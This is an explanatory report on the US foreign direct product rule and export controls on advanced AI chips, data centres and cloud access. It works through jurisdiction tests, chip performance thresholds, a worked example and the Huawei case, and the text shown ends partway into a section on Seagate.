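# The US foreign direct product rule and export controls on AI data centres and cloud access

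## Export licences, AI chips and data centres: the basics

The foreign direct product rule (FDP rule) extends US export controls to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the EAR, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. Nearly all advanced AI chips fall under the FDP rule, since factories in Taiwan make most of them with American tools and software.

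BIS has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. On 19 November 2026 it extended the restrictions to renting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. (The text of this November 2026 rule has "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order.)

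### The two stages of a licence question

A company that wants to ship a product must first determine whether the item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning within US export jurisdiction. If it is, the company must then determine whether the regulations require a licence for that particular shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the official text on jurisdiction, explicitly warns that an item can be subject to the EAR and not need a licence. For example, an office chair made in Ohio is under US jurisdiction, but its maker can send it to most of the world without a licence.

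The first stage is simple for goods leaving the United States, because almost everything on US soil is subject to the EAR, including goods that are only passing through. Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR. Foreign-made items outside the United States are subject to the EAR if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content (the de minimis rule) or meet one of the tests of the FDP rule. A foreign-made item that meets neither condition is generally beyond the EAR as long as it stays out of the United States.

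For the second stage, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* directs the seller to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The first is the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items in which each entry has a code. The main code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and for computers containing them 4A090. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which the seller usually checks against a table of countries, the Country Chart, to see whether the destination requires a licence. Some entries, including 3A090, instead list the destinations that require one. Items under US jurisdiction that are not on the list, such as the chair, are classified as EAR99.

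Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of who will use it or how. These controls have their own part of the regulations, which the eCFR's *Control Policy* reproduces. Some apply to activities, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles, and others to named parties. The best known of the party-based controls is the Entity List, on which BIS places foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. Each listing specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications, often with a presumption of refusal.

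A seller who would otherwise need a licence can sometimes rely on a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. In 2023, for example, BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception. The chips it covered included some very powerful ones not designed or marketed for data centres. Exceptions mostly apply to controls based on the item and the country, and are generally unavailable when a licence is required because of who will use the item or how they will use it.

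### Shipments, countries and the odds of approval

The EAR distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. Shipping it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport, the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country, so it occurs if the server's Malaysian owner hands it to another company in Malaysia or puts it to a different use there, even if the server stays where it is. An export that only transits Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China. Diversion is delivery to a user, place or use other than the one declared or licensed.

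Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau has a separate status in the regulations, so the chip rules usually name it alongside D:5. Several of those rules also apply a headquarters test, under which a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as a Chinese-headquartered company.

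When a seller does need a licence, the chance of getting one depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, while "case-by-case review" has no default and officials weigh the facts of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions. The bureau expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. That estimate gives some idea of how far a presumption of denial acts as a ban in practice.

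The change was also narrow, applying only to exports from the United States. A company still faced a presumption of denial if it reexported the same chip to China from Singapore or sold it to a Chinese-headquartered firm's site in a third country. Whether a shipment is classed as an export or a reexport can therefore determine whether it gets a licence, even when the chip and the buyer are identical.

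### What an AI data centre consists of

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised computers. The computers do their arithmetic on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Cables and switches connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on the same model at once. The data centre also needs electricity, cooling equipment, and staff to run the machines and allocate them among customers.

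AI chips need a lot of power and cooling. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can draw about 700 watts in its server version, so an eight-chip machine uses more power than several households. A buyer without enough electricity cannot use the chips it has ordered. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists advanced chips, products containing them, certain high-bandwidth memory and certain servers among the parts under US control. It treats power, cooling and floor space as infrastructure, which matters to BIS mainly as a sign of whether a buyer can run what it is buying.

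A different company may hold each of these pieces. Suppose a Malaysian property firm owns a building in Johor, a Singaporean company owns the servers inside it, and a specialist contractor operates the site. A customer in Shanghai uses the computing power over the internet, without ever having the chips in its possession. This last arrangement is remote access, which most people know as cloud computing and the industry also sells as "infrastructure as a service". The American chip supplier may have a contract with only one of these four parties, or with none if it sold the chips to a server manufacturer.

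That makes it hard to tell who must apply for a licence and who has the information the application requires. Morgan Lewis advises that when data centres lease their own equipment to customers, the lease should specify who will give exporters the facts and commitments they need. The November 2026 rule puts the duty on whoever makes the transfer, which can be the owner or operator of a site long after the original sale. The rule also had to address the fact that the customer in Shanghai receives no goods.

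### How the rules measure a chip

Regulators need a number that tells an advanced chip from an ordinary one. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

summed over all the processing units on the chip. "MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist very largely of such steps. The industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the figure in trillions of operations per second that a manufacturer prints on the data sheet.

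The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can usually handle short numbers faster than long ones, so a raw speed figure would depend heavily on which format the manufacturer quoted. Multiplying the speed by the bit length adjusts for this. The threshold of 4,800 in the 2023 rule corresponds to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score is used.

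An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

or more than three times that threshold. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in "sparse" data. The EAR disregard it and use the figure for dense data.

TPP is a simple quantity, so regulators can add it up across a whole site, as they do in the November 2026 rule, which has a limit of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. But TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed. It does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips therefore used two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

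### Why Washington restricts computing power

Developers need computing power to train an AI model and then to run it for users. The US government regards this as a security matter. It said in the 2023 rule that advanced chips and supercomputers contribute to weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all three. It also said that China aims to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The November 2026 rule added cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation to the list of dangers.

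These arguments are about what the hardware makes possible. A cluster of chips that trains a customer-service chatbot this month could train a model for finding software vulnerabilities the next, and an observer outside the building would have trouble telling the difference. The rules therefore apply mostly on the basis of computing power and the location of the customer's headquarters, without requiring proof that a Chinese customer works for the military. The November 2026 rule makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat.

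Besides their military aim, the controls are meant to protect the US lead in AI. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar said that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Morrison Foerster likewise describes the controls as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier models with both military and civilian purposes.

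The two aims can call for different policies. BIS justified the January decision to consider H200 sales to China by the need to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. Ten months later it tightened access to similar chips, citing national security. A policy could also achieve the first aim but not the second, if it kept the best chips from Chinese military laboratories but Chinese commercial developers caught up anyway.

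AI also depends on data, engineers and models, but chips are a practical target for export controls because they are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones, and running them in large numbers takes a large building and a lot of power. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy. In January 2025, BIS tried to control model weights, the files that store what a model has learned, through the AI Diffusion Rule. It never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded most of it, including the entry for model weights.

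### Designed in California, made in Taiwan

The fact that chips are physical goods helps Washington control them only if it has authority over them, and much of the supply chain is outside the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Other firms, many also in Asia, build them into servers and ship these to customers around the world. A server can go from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without passing through the United States.

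Under an ordinary idea of exports, the United States would have little authority over that journey, because the chip is a Taiwanese product on its way to a Malaysian buyer. The de minimis rule may not cover it either, because that rule depends on how much controlled American content a product contains, and a chip made in Taiwan may contain too little. The FDP rule closes this gap by basing US control on how the chip was made. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen versions of the FDP rule, and notes that a company can violate US law with an item that has never entered the United States.

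Where an item is made still matters. The easier review policy of January 2026 applied only to exports from the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips there first. To qualify, an exporter had to ship a Taiwanese-made H200 to the United States and then back to Asia.

Legal jurisdiction also does not guarantee control in practice. The EAR give BIS authority to investigate and inspect abroad, but its officials must act with due care in another country's jurisdiction and follow its laws as far as possible. A Malaysian data centre operator has to comply with Malaysian law as well as the EAR. This raises the questions of how far US law reaches over chips, data centres and cloud services outside the United States, and whether the restrictions work, meaning that BIS can enforce them and that they hold back the developers they target.

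## How a foreign-made product comes under US law

Section 734.9 of the EAR contains twelve working versions of the FDP rule. Each version lists its own American inputs, foreign-made products, and destinations, users or uses. The version for advanced chips matters most for AI data centres.

### Origin and legal basis

The idea dates from 1959, when the Commerce Department began to control some goods that foreign companies made from American technical data. For decades the rule was minor and applied mainly to items under military or national security controls. It became prominent in 2020, when BIS wrote a version aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

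On 3 February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the rule into section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) from two places, a list of general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2022). *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the move was meant to clarify that the rule determines whether an item is within the scope of the EAR. The new section initially contained four versions of the rule, and BIS amended it fifteen times between March 2022 and September 2025.

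The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the authority for its rules on jurisdiction. The act empowers the president to control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the seller is American or foreign. It does not define how far that jurisdiction extends, and BIS wrote the foreign direct product (FDP) tests itself. BIS notes in the regulations that they show how much of its legal authority it has used and do not define the limits of that authority. It can therefore widen or narrow the tests without a new act of Congress. Some governments object that the rule exceeds what international law allows.

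### The technology route and the plant route

In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, make or use an item, such as blueprints, process recipes and manuals. Machines do not count as technology. A "direct product" is the immediate result of using technology or software, and it can be a good, a process or a service.

A foreign-made item can qualify in either of two ways:

- **Technology route:** US technology or software → foreign-made item
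- **Plant route:** US technology or software → factory, or a "major component" of it → foreign-made item

A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes from a Californian company's design files is an example of the technology route. The plant route adds a step. Suppose an American company uses its own know-how to build an etching machine, and a Taiwanese factory uses the machine to make chips. The machine is the direct product of US technology, and the chips qualify because they are made in a plant that depends on that machine, even if a Taiwanese company designed them.

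The definition of "major component" makes the plant route very broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as equipment essential to the production of an item, and expressly includes testing equipment. "Production" covers every stage from product engineering through manufacture and assembly to inspection and quality assurance. One essential machine is therefore enough to satisfy this part of the rule, even if it only checks finished chips. The machine can come from a factory in any country, provided its makers used the specified US technology or software.

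The two routes also differ slightly in where the technology must come from. For advanced chips, the technology route requires technology or software that is "subject to the EAR", which can include foreign technology. For instance, a Taiwanese firm's unpublished chip design is subject to the EAR while it is on a server in Oregon. The plant route requires technology or software of US origin.

Both routes cover only products that are the immediate result of the technology or come from the plant itself. Suppose a factory uses American machines to make a chip, a robot manufacturer puts the chip in a robot, and the robot assembles toasters. The chip qualifies under the plant route, but its presence in the robot does not by itself make the toasters qualify. However, BIS has extended the rule's reach for some chipmaking equipment by adding a test based on the chips inside it.

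### Why the rule covers most advanced chip factories

An advanced chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Machines deposit thin layers of material, print patterns on them, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the equipment for these steps. Important foreign suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

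To avoid the plant route, a factory would have to replace every essential machine that derives from the specified US technology or software, at every stage of production. Buying most of its equipment from non-US suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron would not be enough. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's advanced processors and memory chips, all use American machines. The section has no exemption for factories in China, so an advanced chip that a Chinese company makes on American equipment can be subject to the EAR even if it never leaves the country.

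The American technology does not have to be especially sensitive. The lists of qualifying inputs include entries such as 3E991, which covers less advanced electronics technology that companies can send to most countries without a licence. A foreign factory's products can be subject to the EAR even if the machine that makes them needed no US licence when the factory bought it.

The rule can also cover chip designs, because of the software used to create them. The American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the US-based design software business of Germany's Siemens dominate the market for software for laying out advanced chips. The immediate product of this software is a layout, which is itself technology, so a Chinese company's chip design can come under US jurisdiction before the chip is made. The advanced computing version of the rule specifically includes technology for making chips or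 masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) developed by a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

It is less clear whether a finished chip is also the "immediate" product of the design software, since the layout comes in between. This usually doesn't matter, because the factory has American machines and the plant route covers the chip anyway. Software can also count under the plant route if a toolmaker used it to produce a machine that the factory needs.

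In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied similar reasoning to chipmaking equipment, adding two versions of the rule. Under these, a foreign-made machine can qualify because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment. Modern machines contain many chips, so a Dutch or Japanese machine could meet this part of the test because of a small controller inside it. Making a chip includes packaging and testing it for this purpose, so a controller chip fabricated entirely on Japanese machines would still count if the company that packaged it relied on an American tester.

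### The versions now in force

Meeting one of the two routes is only part of the test. Every version of the rule has three elements: a specified American input, a specified foreign-made output, and a target. A transaction must match all three elements of the same version before the item is subject to the EAR under that version. The first two elements are the "product scope" in the regulations, and the target can be a destination, an end user or an end use.

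The rule mostly defines inputs and outputs by their codes on the Commerce Control List. The first digit of a code gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter gives the type of item (A for finished goods, B for production and test equipment, D for software, E for technology). For example, 3E001 is a kind of electronics technology.

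The table below simplifies these codes. It is based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), with later changes from the regulation as of April 2026. In every version, the input can lead to the output through either the technology route or the plant route.

| Version and paragraph | American input | Foreign-made output | Target |
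|---|---|---|---|
| National security (b) | Technology or software for which the recipient must give a written assurance | Items with national security controls | Country Groups D:1, E:1, E:2 |
| Spacecraft, "9x515" (c) | Spacecraft technology or software | Spacecraft items | D:5, E:1, E:2 |
| Military, "600 series" (d) | Technology or software for certain military items | Certain military items | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5, E:1, E:2 |
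| Entity List, footnote 1 (e)(1) | Specified electronics, computer and telecoms technology or software | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (e)(2) | As for footnote 1, plus encryption | Any item | Listed organisations, mostly in Chinese supercomputing and chip design |
| Entity List, footnote 5 (e)(3) | Specified semiconductor technology or software | Many types of chipmaking equipment | Listed companies, and facilities in D:5 countries or Macau that make advanced logic or DRAM memory chips |
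| Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea (f) | Any technology or software on the Commerce Control List | Any item on that list or on two supplementary lists | Those territories, and listed parts or equipment made in or going to them |
| Russian and Belarusian military and procurement (g) | Any technology or software on the Commerce Control List | Any item | Organisations with footnote 3 on the Entity List |
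| Advanced computing (h) | Specified electronics, computer, telecoms and encryption technology or software | Advanced chips, computers containing them, and technology for both | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer (i) | Much the same as for advanced computing | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau, and parts for them |
| Iran (j) | Technology or software in Categories 3 to 9 | Items in Categories 3 to 9 or on a supplementary list | Iran, its government, and listed parts or equipment located in or going to Iran |
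| Chipmaking equipment (k) | Specified semiconductor technology or software | The most sensitive chipmaking equipment | D:5 countries and Macau |

Countries in Group D:1 raise concerns about national security, those in D:3 about chemical and biological weapons, and those in D:4 about missiles. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain countries that the US government regards as supporters of terrorism or keeps under a broad embargo, such as Iran and Cuba.

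BIS generally covers a wider range of products when the target is narrow, and a smaller range when it is broad. If the target is a named organisation, the rule often covers "any item", which can include a simple power-control chip. The advanced computing version applies worldwide but covers only a short list of products. The supercomputer version also covers any item, because its target is a particular use in China or Macau. It could apply to a cooling pump or a cable for such a machine, if the factory that made it depends on the kind of American equipment specified in the rule.

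Under most versions of the rule, the same foreign-made product can be inside or outside US jurisdiction depending on the buyer. If a South Korean factory makes an ordinary memory chip on American machines and sells it to a Brazilian phone maker with no connection to a listed target, the chip may well be outside the EAR. The same chip is subject to the EAR under footnote 1 if Huawei orders it.

All the versions from footnote 1 down the table also depend on "knowledge" of the target. Under the EAR, this means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from ignored warning signs. A Korean supplier that knows its chip will go into equipment ordered by Huawei cannot avoid the rule by selling through a distributor. BIS can also notify a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. If officials give this notice orally, they must confirm it in writing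 within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still assess for itself whether its items are covered.

The versions of the rule based on the Entity List may also cover unlisted companies that listed organisations own. In September 2025, BIS extended these versions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed organisations, if at least one of those owners has the relevant footnote. It then suspended this change from November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the change is now back in effect.

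A thirteenth version, in paragraph (l), covered AI model weights. It treated the chips in a foreign data centre as the "plant" and the trained model as the product, so a model could be subject to the EAR because a company had trained it on controlled hardware. This version applied only to items in list entry 4E091. The November 2026 rule removed that entry, Morrison Foerster reports, so the version no longer covered anything.

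### From China to the whole world

The advanced computing version was much narrower at first. An early text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, applied it to items going to China or Macau, including those that would go there inside another product. It also covered chip production technology developed by companies headquartered in either place. A Taiwanese-made chip shipped to Malaysia was therefore not covered unless the seller knew that it would continue to China or Macau.

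By November 2024, the rule covered two kinds of sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024). The first was sales to destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for certain US partners in groups A:5 and A:6. The second was sales anywhere in the world to companies that had their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore come within the rule because its parent was Chinese.

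The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced these destinations with "any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster says the decision not to enforce that rule left companies unsure which parts were still valid. The November 2026 rule settled the point by keeping "any location worldwide".

As a result, US jurisdiction over advanced chips made with American technology or equipment no longer depends on where they are sent. A Taiwanese-made AI server sold to a German company in Frankfurt is subject to the EAR, although the sale may not need a licence. The server stays subject to the EAR after the sale, so the regulations can apply if the German owner resells it or changes its use.

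This matters for the November 2026 controls on renting, which cover data centres anywhere. Under the 2024 target, a server in a German-owned data centre could have been outside US jurisdiction, because neither its location nor its owner would have matched the target. A licence requirement for how the data centre used the server would then not have applied.

### A worked example: from California to Johor

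Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, similar to Nvidia's H100. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Another Taiwanese company puts eight of the chips in a server and sells it to a data centre company in Johor, Malaysia, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. The chips and the server never enter the United States.

The test for the chip has four steps:

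1. **Location.** The chip is foreign-made and outside the United States, so it is not automatically subject to the EAR.
2. **American input.** The design files from California are technology subject to the EAR, and the chip is their direct product. TSMC's factory also has essential machines that derive from US technology. The chip therefore qualifies under both routes, though one would be enough.
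3. **Foreign-made output.** The chip belongs in entry 3A090, which is one of the outputs in the advanced computing version.
4. **Target.** The seller knows that the chip is going into a server bound for Malaysia. Since the target is the whole world, this is enough.

The chip is subject to the EAR. TSMC would have to assume much the same about the third step even if it knew less about the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that when a company that makes or packages advanced logic chips exports one, the chip falls under the top tier of 3A090 and is for data centres. The company can rebut this presumption only in certain permitted ways, and the November 2026 rule reduced the number of those ways for some chip designers.

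The server must be tested separately. It falls under entry 4A090, which the advanced computing version also covers, and it is also going to Malaysia, so whether the rule applies depends on how the server company made it. Unlike the versions for chipmaking equipment, the advanced computing version has no clause that covers a product simply because it contains a qualifying chip.

In practice, the server will probably qualify. Chip designers usually give server manufacturers detailed board designs, technical specifications and software. If the Taiwanese company built the server from controlled Californian designs, the server is a direct product of US technology. It could also qualify under the plant route if the assembly line relied on an American testing machine. A server company could argue that its product was outside this version of the rule only if it used neither such designs nor such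 equipment, and the chips inside would still have been subject to the EAR when it bought them.

The chip and server would be subject to the EAR today even if the Chinese parent were based in Kuala Lumpur instead of Shanghai. The 2024 text would have covered the sale only because of the Shanghai headquarters, since Malaysia was not a listed destination. The parent's headquarters now matters at the next stage, when the seller determines whether it needs a licence.

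### How the de minimis rule differs

The FDP rule depends on how a company made a product, while the de minimis rule depends on the product's contents. The calculation is

US share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product) × 100

The product is subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule if the share is above 25% for most destinations, or above 10% for countries in groups E:1 and E:2. The share is calculated from fair market prices, so a company cannot lower it by buying American parts from an affiliate at an artificially low price.

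The manufacturer counts as "controlled" only the US-origin parts that would generally need a licence if sent separately to the same destination. Parts that would need a licence only because of the particular end user or end use do not count. The same product can therefore have a different share of controlled content depending on its destination.

For example, a German company might sell a laboratory instrument for $200,000 that contains $60,000 of American parts. If $36,000 of those parts would need a licence for Vietnam, the share is 36,000 ÷ 200,000, or 18%. That is below the 25% limit, so the de minimis rule does not bring a sale there under US law. The limit for Iran is 10%, which the same 18% would exceed. Many more of the parts would probably need a licence for Iran, and if all of them did, the share would be 30%.

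The price of the finished product also matters. If the German company cut its price to $140,000, the same $36,000 of controlled parts would make up 25.7% of the value, and the instrument would be subject to the EAR when shipped to Vietnam.

Suppose an AI chip made in Taiwan sells for $30,000 and contains no controlled parts of US origin. Its US share is 0%, even though it was designed in California and the factory runs on American machines, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines, technology and source code used to design or produce a foreign-made item do not count as part of its contents. The chip therefore falls outside the de minimis rule, but the FDP rule covers it, whatever its destination.

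If the German company developed the instrument without the specified US technology or software and made it without essential American equipment, neither FDP route applies. But a 30% share of controlled American parts would still make it subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule. Meeting either test makes an item subject to the EAR, so a company that has calculated a low US share still has to check the FDP rule.

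Some products have no minimum share of US content. A product going to a D:5 country comes under US law if it contains any amount of certain US military or spacecraft content. BIS has a similar rule for some advanced chipmaking machines, but it exempts one type if the machine is on the export control list of the country that first exported it. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

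The November 2026 rule also sets no minimum share of US content for its data centre control. Morrison Foerster explains that a reseller that knows of a prohibited data centre use cannot avoid the control on the grounds that an advanced US-origin chip is only a small part of a foreign-made server's value. This affects chips made in the United States most directly, since Taiwanese-made chips are normally subject to the EAR through the FDP rule instead.

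### Supply-chain certificates

A company that buys a component usually has no direct knowledge of how companies further up the supply chain made it. BIS therefore provides a model certificate that companies can pass along the chain. In it, the supplier describes the item, names the customer, and states which versions of the FDP rule would apply if the item went to a target they cover. An authorised official of the supplier signs the certificate. The statement is conditional because the supplier may not know the final destination.

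The certificate is voluntary. Any company in the supply chain can issue one or request one from a company further up, and several companies in a joint production process can sign a single document. A buyer that relies on a certificate has to keep it and still make its own checks, and BIS says the certificate is not the only step a careful company should take.

The model wording also no longer matches the rule. CustomsMobile's *Model Certification for Purposes of the FDP Rule* (2026), a copy of the official text from late August 2026, still described the old country-based target for advanced computing. It had no options for footnote 5 or the separate chipmaking equipment version, because BIS had last amended the text in April 2024. A supplier that copied it unchanged could tell a customer that an AI chip was subject to the EAR only for certain countries, more than a year and a half after BIS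 had made the target worldwide.

### Tracing technology through several suppliers

The test is hardest to apply to ordinary components. Suppose a company in Vietnam makes network switches and receives an order from a Chinese supercomputing centre with a footnote 4 listing. The rule can cover "any item", including a basic switch. The company has to find out whether it used the specified technology or software to make the switch, or whether any essential machine on its production line derives from US-origin technology or software of the specified kind.

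A foreign company may not be able to tell from its own records whether the plant route covers its product. Its testing machine might come from a Japanese toolmaker that licensed a design from an American firm twenty years ago. To apply the plant route, someone has to know which technology the toolmaker used, where that technology came from and which code it has on the Commerce Control List. Someone also has to decide whether the machine is "essential", a word that the definition of "major component" uses but does not explain.

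The same questions apply to the components inside the switch. The Vietnamese company may buy its circuit boards from a firm in Thailand, which buys chips through a distributor in Singapore. Another firm may have packaged those chips for a factory in Taiwan. The factory knows which machines it uses, but it may treat this as a trade secret, and it may not know exactly what technology went into each machine. Suppliers can pass an answer down this chain in a certificate, but the certificate is only as reliable as the information held by the company that signed it.

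Companies higher up the chain have the opposite problem. The Taiwanese factory may know that its machines meet the plant route but not that its chips will end up in equipment for a listed customer. The footnote 4 version depends on knowledge, so the chips may fall outside it when the factory sells them. If the distributor later learns who the customer is, the same chips can become subject to the EAR.

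Asking BIS does not remove all the uncertainty. BIS can classify a product and give advisory opinions, and it alone is responsible for deciding whether an item is subject to the EAR. But under its regulations, companies may not rely on its classifications or advisory opinions as decisions on that question. A company with doubtful records may find it safer to assume that the FDP rule applies.

Most AI chips do not raise these difficulties. The American designers know where their technology came from, the leading factories use American machines, and the rule covers destinations worldwide. A seller in the California-to-Johor example can establish US jurisdiction without tracing every machine, because one qualifying route is enough. Jurisdiction is harder to determine for products such as network equipment and power components, where it can depend on a single machine several suppliers away.

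## What the rule achieved against Huawei, Russia and Chinese chip designers

Huawei was the first large test of whether the FDP rule could cut a company off from foreign factories. The Chinese company was the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment and, for part of 2020, the largest seller of smartphones. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but this had little effect on its main supply of processors, because its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan, largely outside the US rules of the time.

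### How Huawei lost TSMC

In May 2020 BIS extended the FDP rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using certain American equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei but had a 120-day grace period to finish chips already in production. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if they were made with the same equipment. BIS closed this gap in August by extending the rule to any qualifying item if Huawei was a party to the deal or the item would go into Huawei's equipment.

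The August version put duties on companies far up the supply chain. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of questions and answers, describes a component maker whose customer builds products for several buyers, including Huawei. The component maker needs a licence for the parts that will end up with Huawei. If it knows that some will but cannot find out how many, it needs a licence for all of them. The customer must confirm that a licence exists before it ships the finished product.

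TSMC complied, although Huawei had accounted for about 14% of its revenue in 2019. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Other customers soon took up the spare capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew in 2020 and 2021.

As Huawei's stock of TSMC chips ran down, its revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its consumer division's revenue halved. By industry estimates, it shipped about 190 million phones in 2020 and 35 million in 2021.

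The phone figures somewhat overstate the effect. Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor, in November 2020, and Honor had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year. The sale explains a little under half of the drop, though Huawei said it sold Honor because it could no longer get the components it needed. Huawei's sales outside China had also been hurt by the loss of Google's apps in 2019, before the FDP rule applied to its chips.

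BIS also reduced the rule's effect on Huawei by granting licences. It considered applications case by case if the item could support only 4G or older networks, and applied a presumption of denial to most others. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, got a licence for 4G phone chips, so Huawei's main phones of 2021 did not have 5G. A congressional committee released documents that year showing that BIS had approved licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers in under six months. Licences only permit sales, so actual shipments may have been much smaller.

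### The return with Chinese-made chips

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a processor made in China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. (Nanometre figures name generations of chipmaking, and a smaller number means a newer one.) Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, 3% below its 2020 level.

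The FDP rule also legally covered the new processor, because SMIC's factories contain American machines. But BIS had no practical way to stop a Chinese factory from delivering to a Chinese customer. The rule had worked earlier because TSMC complied with it. TSMC risked losing American suppliers and customers, and its government cooperated with Washington. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so it had less to lose by supplying Huawei.

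The rule kept Huawei out of the market for advanced phones for almost three years. When Huawei returned, its chips were made with an older process than the 3-nanometre one TSMC was by then using for Apple. Losing TSMC also gave Huawei a strong reason to invest in Chinese suppliers. It is hard to say how much of that investment would have happened anyway, since self-sufficiency in chips was already Chinese policy.

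### Seagate and the meaning of "essential"

Only three companies make hard disk drives in large numbers: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. After the August 2020 change, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate, an American company with factories in Asia, continued until September 2021 and became Huawei's only source. It sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives for more than $1.1 billion.

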